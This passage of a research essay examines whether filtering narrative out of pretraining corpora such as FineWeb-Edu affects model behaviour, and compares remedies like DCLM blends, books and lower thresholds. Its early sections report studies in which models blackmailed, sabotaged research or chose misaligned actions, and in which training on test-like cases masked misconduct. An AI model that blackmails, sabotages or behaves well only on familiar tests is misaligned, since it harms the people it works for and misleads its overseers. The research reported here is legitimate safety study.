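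Some exposure to bad behaviour may even be useful. After post-training, and with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, a model trained on extra documents about bad AI chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes it easier for later training to correct such behaviour. When they added the documents only near the end, the benefit disappeared and the rates were 42–43%.

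A defender of filtering can also point out that FineWeb-Edu is rich in history, which is full of people making decisions, and presumably keeps a good deal of explicit writing on ethics. The success of Anthropic's advice conversations suggests that explicit reasoning can improve a model's behaviour substantially. A textbook can teach a model why blackmail is wrong, but it may not teach the model to recognise blackmail when a character merely mentions over lunch that he has seen some photographs. Stories are full of such scenes, but nobody has tested whether a model needs them.

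### Can later training make up the difference?

Post-training can clearly change some of the behavior a model learns in pretraining. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of trials in some scenarios, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same evaluation. Post-training also removed most of the differences in personality scores between Tice and colleagues' models. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer post-training will make assistants less like the characters they learned in pretraining.

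Pretraining still affected the choices that Tice and colleagues measured after post-training. The model pretrained on extra documents about good AI chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model, although both had identical post-training and the same prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of their constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

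Studies disagree on whether documents need to be added early in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only at the end. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15% with half a billion tokens of late documents, mixed with as much ordinary text, compared with 13% when the documents appeared throughout training. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), passages reflecting on values worked better when added from the start than in midtraining, and only the early version improved the model's choices in dilemmas about AI risk. If early text has effects that late text can't reproduce, a shortage of stories would be harder to repair.

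Training a model on cases that resemble a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases resembling the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that training on such cases lowered misconduct on the test without improving results on a separate automated audit, so good conduct learned this way may not carry over to new situations.

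Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations that safety training didn't cover. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, a lack of stories would affect behavior least in ordinary chats and most in unusual situations that nobody thought to train for.

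### The experiment nobody has run

Comparing the behavior of models trained on Hugging Face's FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu wouldn't show whether fewer stories make a difference, because the two corpora also differ in how much science, slang, advertising and much else they contain.

A cleaner test would train several models on versions of one corpus, varying only the share of ordinary human narrative, for example 0.5%, 2% or 8% of the tokens. Explanatory text on the same subjects would take the place of the removed narrative, so an article about dementia might replace a daughter's account of her father's dementia. The amount of text about AI would stay the same. Every model would then get identical post-training, and researchers would test how it advises people, how it acts as an agent, and what it does in situations unlike any in its post-training.

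Testing whether fewer stories change a model's behavior would be affordable. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so training three models on each of three mixtures would cost roughly $315,000. The repeated runs matter because the effect may be small, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one run per mixture. If the models behaved alike, that would be reassuring about models of this size, but larger models might still learn more from stories.

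## Ways to keep narrative in a filtered corpus

A developer can keep far more stories than FineWeb-Edu does and still get most of the gain on exam questions. The best-tested way is to mix FineWeb-Edu with text that a different filter selected. This roughly doubles the share of creative writing and lowers the MMLU score by about half a point. Lowering the threshold for stories alone might keep more of them, but nobody seems to have tried it.

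### A separate cut for each kind of text

Under a single threshold, a short story must reach the same score as a chemistry lesson to enter the corpus. Wettig and colleagues instead decided how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then took the highest-scoring pages in each combination until they reached that amount. A story about a divorce is then ranked only against other stories about family life, and it can be included with a score that would exclude a chemistry lesson.

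To choose the amounts, the team trained 512 tiny models on a billion tokens each, with a different random mixture of formats for each model, and did the same for topics. They fitted a regression to predict how well a mixture prepares a model for MMLU and HellaSwag, and searched for the mixture with the best prediction. Then they multiplied each format's share by each topic's share. If 20% of the text should be blogs and 5% should be about social life, blogs about social life get 1%. Training each set of tiny models took about 360 processor-hours, roughly twice as many as training one full comparison model.

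The tuned amounts raised FineWeb-Edu's average over nine tests from 54.2 to 56.2. The team tuned for HellaSwag, so its rise from 56.0 to 62.5 is less surprising, but PIQA also rose, from 69.9 to 73.3. MMLU hardly changed. A developer can therefore keep the filter and still fix its weakness on commonsense tests.

Fiction did worse than under the filter alone. The table gives each label's percentage of the text. The last column gives calculated percentages for a blend of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% text from the DCLM project's filter.

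| Label | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | Tuned mixture | DCLM filter | 60/40 blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 19.7 | 26.0 | 20.1 |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Social Life (topic) | 4.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The tuned mixture allots 0.3% to Creative Writing, less than a quarter of the share the educational filter leaves. In a 30-billion-token training set, that is about 90 million tokens instead of 390 million. Applying the same mixture to text ranked by the DCLM filter raised the average score from 55.1 to 56.1 and cut the share of creative writing from 5.4% to 0.3%. Fiction does little to raise scores on MMLU or HellaSwag, so a mixture tuned for those benchmarks keeps little of it.

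The loss falls unevenly, because the mixture also quadruples the share of Social Life. Multiplying the shares gives a rough idea:

| Creative writing about | FineWeb-Edu | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Social Life | 5 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
| History | 35 million tokens | 4 million tokens |

On these figures, stories about families and friends keep about the same share of the corpus, while historical fiction loses nearly all of its share. The FineWeb-Edu column again depends on the assumption that the filter treats topic and format independently. Both columns are also calculated from small, rounded shares, and Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise.

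The method doesn't inherently disfavor fiction. A team could add a third target, such as how well each tiny model predicts unseen human short stories. It wouldn't need to train new tiny models, because the existing ones were trained on random mixtures and the target matters only when the team fits the regression. The team can usefully measure how well models this small predict a story, even though the models couldn't write one.

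A developer could also skip the search and hold Creative Writing at its natural 1.9%. That would keep the top 15% of creative writing by educational score, instead of 10%. But the classifier's scores would still determine which stories are kept, presumably fables, historical tales and annotated classics. Picking stories at random would avoid this. Random selection across the whole corpus gives worse results, averaging 54.6 with the tuned mixture, compared with 56.2 for selection by the classifier. For a format that makes up 2% of the text, the loss should be very small.

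### Blending with a differently filtered corpus

At the same 15% cut, the DCLM filter keeps about 43% of creative writing and the educational classifier keeps 10%, although the DCLM filter wasn't designed to keep fiction. The most likely reason is that it was trained partly on chatbot conversations, and people often ask chatbots for stories and poems. If so, it may give higher scores to human stories that read like a chatbot's.

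Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, describe how Hugging Face combined the two corpora to train a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first trained test models on 350 billion tokens of each corpus and of two blends:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
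| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The team chose the 60/40 blend, which keeps nearly all of FineWeb-Edu's advantage on exam questions and of DCLM's advantage on HellaSwag. The differences between the two blends are less reliable. The 40/60 blend scored below both of its source corpora on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, and the simplest explanation is noise.

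If the WebOrganizer shares hold for the published corpora, creative writing makes up this much of the chosen blend:

0.6 × 1.3% + 0.4 × 5.4% ≈ 2.9%

That is more than twice FineWeb-Edu's share and 1.5 times the unfiltered web's. The result depends mostly on the 5.4%, which Wettig and colleagues measured after keeping the top 15% of their own corpus. If the published DCLM corpus's share were 3%, the blend's would be 2%.

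The gain in distinct text is larger. SmolLM2's first training stage used 6 trillion tokens, of which 10% was code and the rest was the blend. The blend's share amounts to about 2.5 passes through FineWeb-Edu, which has 17 billion tokens of creative writing, and a little over half a pass through DCLM, which would add about 117 billion more, though some will be duplicates. Training for that long on FineWeb-Edu alone would have gone through the same 17 billion tokens about four times.

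Ben Allal and colleagues later raised DCLM's share to 60% because this slightly improved MMLU scores in a multiple-choice format. On the same assumptions, the change had the side effect of raising creative writing to 3.8% of the web text.

For two smaller models, the blend probably lost its side effect of preserving stories. The team got the best results by running the educational classifier over DCLM too, removing pages that scored 0 and downsampling those that scored 1 or 2. Most fan fiction and many novel chapters would fall into those groups. Blending in a second corpus preserves stories only if that corpus isn't filtered in the same way as the first.

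### Books and machine-written stories

Books add narrative that the web mostly lacks, and they don't have to go through the educational classifier. SmolLM2's team used them near the end of training, when it taught the model to handle longer texts. For the last 75 billion tokens, 20% of the mixture came from the books in Dolma, which are from Project Gutenberg. Those 15 billion tokens are almost as much as all the creative writing in FineWeb-Edu, although some of the books are nonfiction. The team chose the books to get long documents and didn't test how they affected the model's stories.

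The final trillion tokens also included 4% from Cosmopedia v2, a 30-billion-token collection of machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. If a third of that 4% were stories, the model would have trained on about 13 billion tokens of them. But a language model wrote these stories, so they can convey only what that model had already learned about people, along with its habits of plot and tone.

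Recipes for very small models rely even more on narrative text. In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) built two corpora for BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Both include text from FineWeb-Edu, TinyStories (machine-written stories for early learners) and novels from Project Gutenberg.

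| | 10-million-word corpus | 100-million-word corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg fiction | 1.5 million words | 1.7 million words |
| TinyStories | 1 million | 35 million |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2 million | 21 million |
| Average score, this corpus | 37.5 | 34.1 |
| Average score, BabyLM's standard corpus | 37.5 | 38.1 |

As the corpus grew tenfold, human fiction stayed almost constant and synthetic stories grew to 35 times their former size. Training on the larger corpus also gave clearly worse results than training on the standard one, mainly because the entity-tracking score fell from 35 to 15. Haller and colleagues changed every other source at the same time as TinyStories, so the experiment can't show which source caused the decline.

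Adding books after pretraining is much cheaper. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, took the base versions of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters and trained them further on 18 million tokens from 150 books, spread evenly across genres. This further training covered only plain text, so they then added back part of what instruction training had taught the original chat model:

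new weights = book-trained weights + 0.6 × (chat model's weights − base model's weights)

A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded sets of stories that were complete and varied. The results for the Llama model, on scales from 0 to 1, were:

| | Original chat model | After the books | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning without books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of genre, tone, style and names | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
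| Stories that reach a proper ending | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After training on the books, the model wrote more varied stories but hardly ever finished one. This may be partly because the researchers had cut the books into passages of 500 to 800 tokens, few of which end a story. Reinforcement learning fixed this problem, and it produced much more variety when the model had trained on the books first.

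The books may not be the only reason the book-trained model's stories were more varied. The researchers restored only 60% of its instruction training, and they found that stories become less varied as that percentage rises. They did not run a control using the original base model with the same 60% and no books. The study also measures how much stories differ from one another, which is a poor guide to whether their characters have believable motives. And 18 million tokens, about a thousandth of the creative writing in FineWeb-Edu, can hardly replace what a filter removed from pretraining.

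### A lower threshold

Hugging Face chose the threshold of 3 by training one small model at each cutoff. Penedo and colleagues report that these models had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens, while Hugging Face's online account gives 1.82 billion parameters and 8 billion tokens. The runs were short by either account, and Hugging Face cautions online that their text came from one snapshot and might not represent the whole dataset. A run on 350 billion tokens confirmed the choice, apart from a slight loss on HellaSwag. None of the tests involved writing or following a long story, so the experiment gives no reason to think 3 is the right threshold for fiction.

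Lowering the threshold to 2 for all text would restore perhaps 55 to 65 billion tokens of distinct fiction. Creative writing's share of the corpus would barely change, from 1.3% now to 1.3–1.5%, because everything else would grow too. A developer with a fixed training budget would get almost no extra stories and would lose about a point of average benchmark score, based on the three-run comparison in *GneissWeb*.

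Lowering the threshold for creative writing alone would make more sense. Hugging Face has already published the pages that score exactly 2. The developer would run the WebOrganizer format classifier over them and add only the creative writing to FineWeb-Edu. On the earlier estimates, this would raise creative writing to between 5% and 6% of the corpus and enlarge the corpus by less than 5%. If most stories score 0 or 1, as the prompt's wording suggests, the share might reach only about 3%.

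The format classifier would have to process about 4.1 trillion tokens. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 processor-hours, which suggests this job would take at least 1,600. It would probably take several times that, because the format classifier reads much more of each page. That is a modest amount of compute for a team training a large model, and the result would be reusable.

This still leaves out the hypothetical fan fiction about reporting a friend, which would score 0. To keep such pages, a developer would have to stop applying the educational score to creative writing and find another way to remove badly written or garbled text.

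### A prompt that credits stories

A new scoring prompt could help keep narrative in a filtered corpus. *TBDFiltering* uses a prompt about a library for a new mind, which names children's stories as worth keeping. *QuRating* has a separate criterion for polished writing, and fiction ranked near the top on it. Neither paper scores a text on whether it shows someone making a choice, but a new prompt could easily include that. It might award one point if the reader can tell what a character wants, another if the character could have acted differently, and another if the text shows how the choice affects somebody else.

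Hugging Face adapted its method to mathematics and code but built nothing similar for narrative. For mathematics, Ben Allal and colleagues wrote a prompt that rewards step-by-step solutions and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. They then looked for websites with at least ten good pages and collected more pages from those sites. Models trained on the best of this text scored twice as high on one mathematics test, and six times as high on another, as models trained on an earlier collection. For code, the team trained a separate classifier for each of 15 programming languages and found that a threshold of 2 worked better than 3 for Java.

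Searching by website should work well for stories because a few large archives host so many of them. It would also find sites such as AO3, which has asked Common Crawl not to crawl it. A developer who wants to respect that request would have to exclude some of the richest sources.

Wettig and colleagues doubt that rewording a prompt can produce exactly the right preference for a particular kind of text, and prefer to set the share of each kind directly. I agree that prompts are a poor way to control shares, because nobody can predict from a prompt's wording whether stories will end up as 2% of a corpus or 10%. But setting the share doesn't determine which stories are included. A developer could fix the share of creative writing and then rank the stories with a prompt written for narrative.

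The new classifier would also need to process more than the first 512 tokens. Otherwise it would give high scores to stories that open with a dilemma but miss those that build up to one.

### How much human narrative each remedy restores

For a model trained on 350 billion tokens, the amounts of human creative writing would be roughly as follows. They include poems and lyrics.

| Corpus | Share | Tokens | Has anyone trained a model on it? |
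|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3% | 4.6 billion | yes |
| Mixture tuned to MMLU and HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1 billion | yes |
| Threshold of 2 for everything | 1.3–1.5% | 4.6–5.2 billion | yes |
| Creative writing held at its natural share | 1.9% | 6.7 billion | no |
| 60/40 blend with DCLM | 2.9% | 10 billion | yes |
| Threshold of 2 for creative writing only | 3–6% | 11–21 billion | no |

Books could be added alongside any of these methods. In SmolLM2's proportions they would add only about half a billion tokens, but a developer could easily add more, and a token from a novel is probably more useful for this purpose than a token from the web. A whole novel includes a character's choice and its consequences, while a sample chapter often stops before either. However, most freely available novels are old, so they show few people dealing with modern work, medicine or technology.

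Although the table doesn't show it, the blend also brings comment sections back to 7.6% of the text, close to their share of the unfiltered web, and restores some of the user reviews. This may help as much as the extra fiction if models learn about people largely from people explaining what annoyed them, as the results for opinion writing hint.
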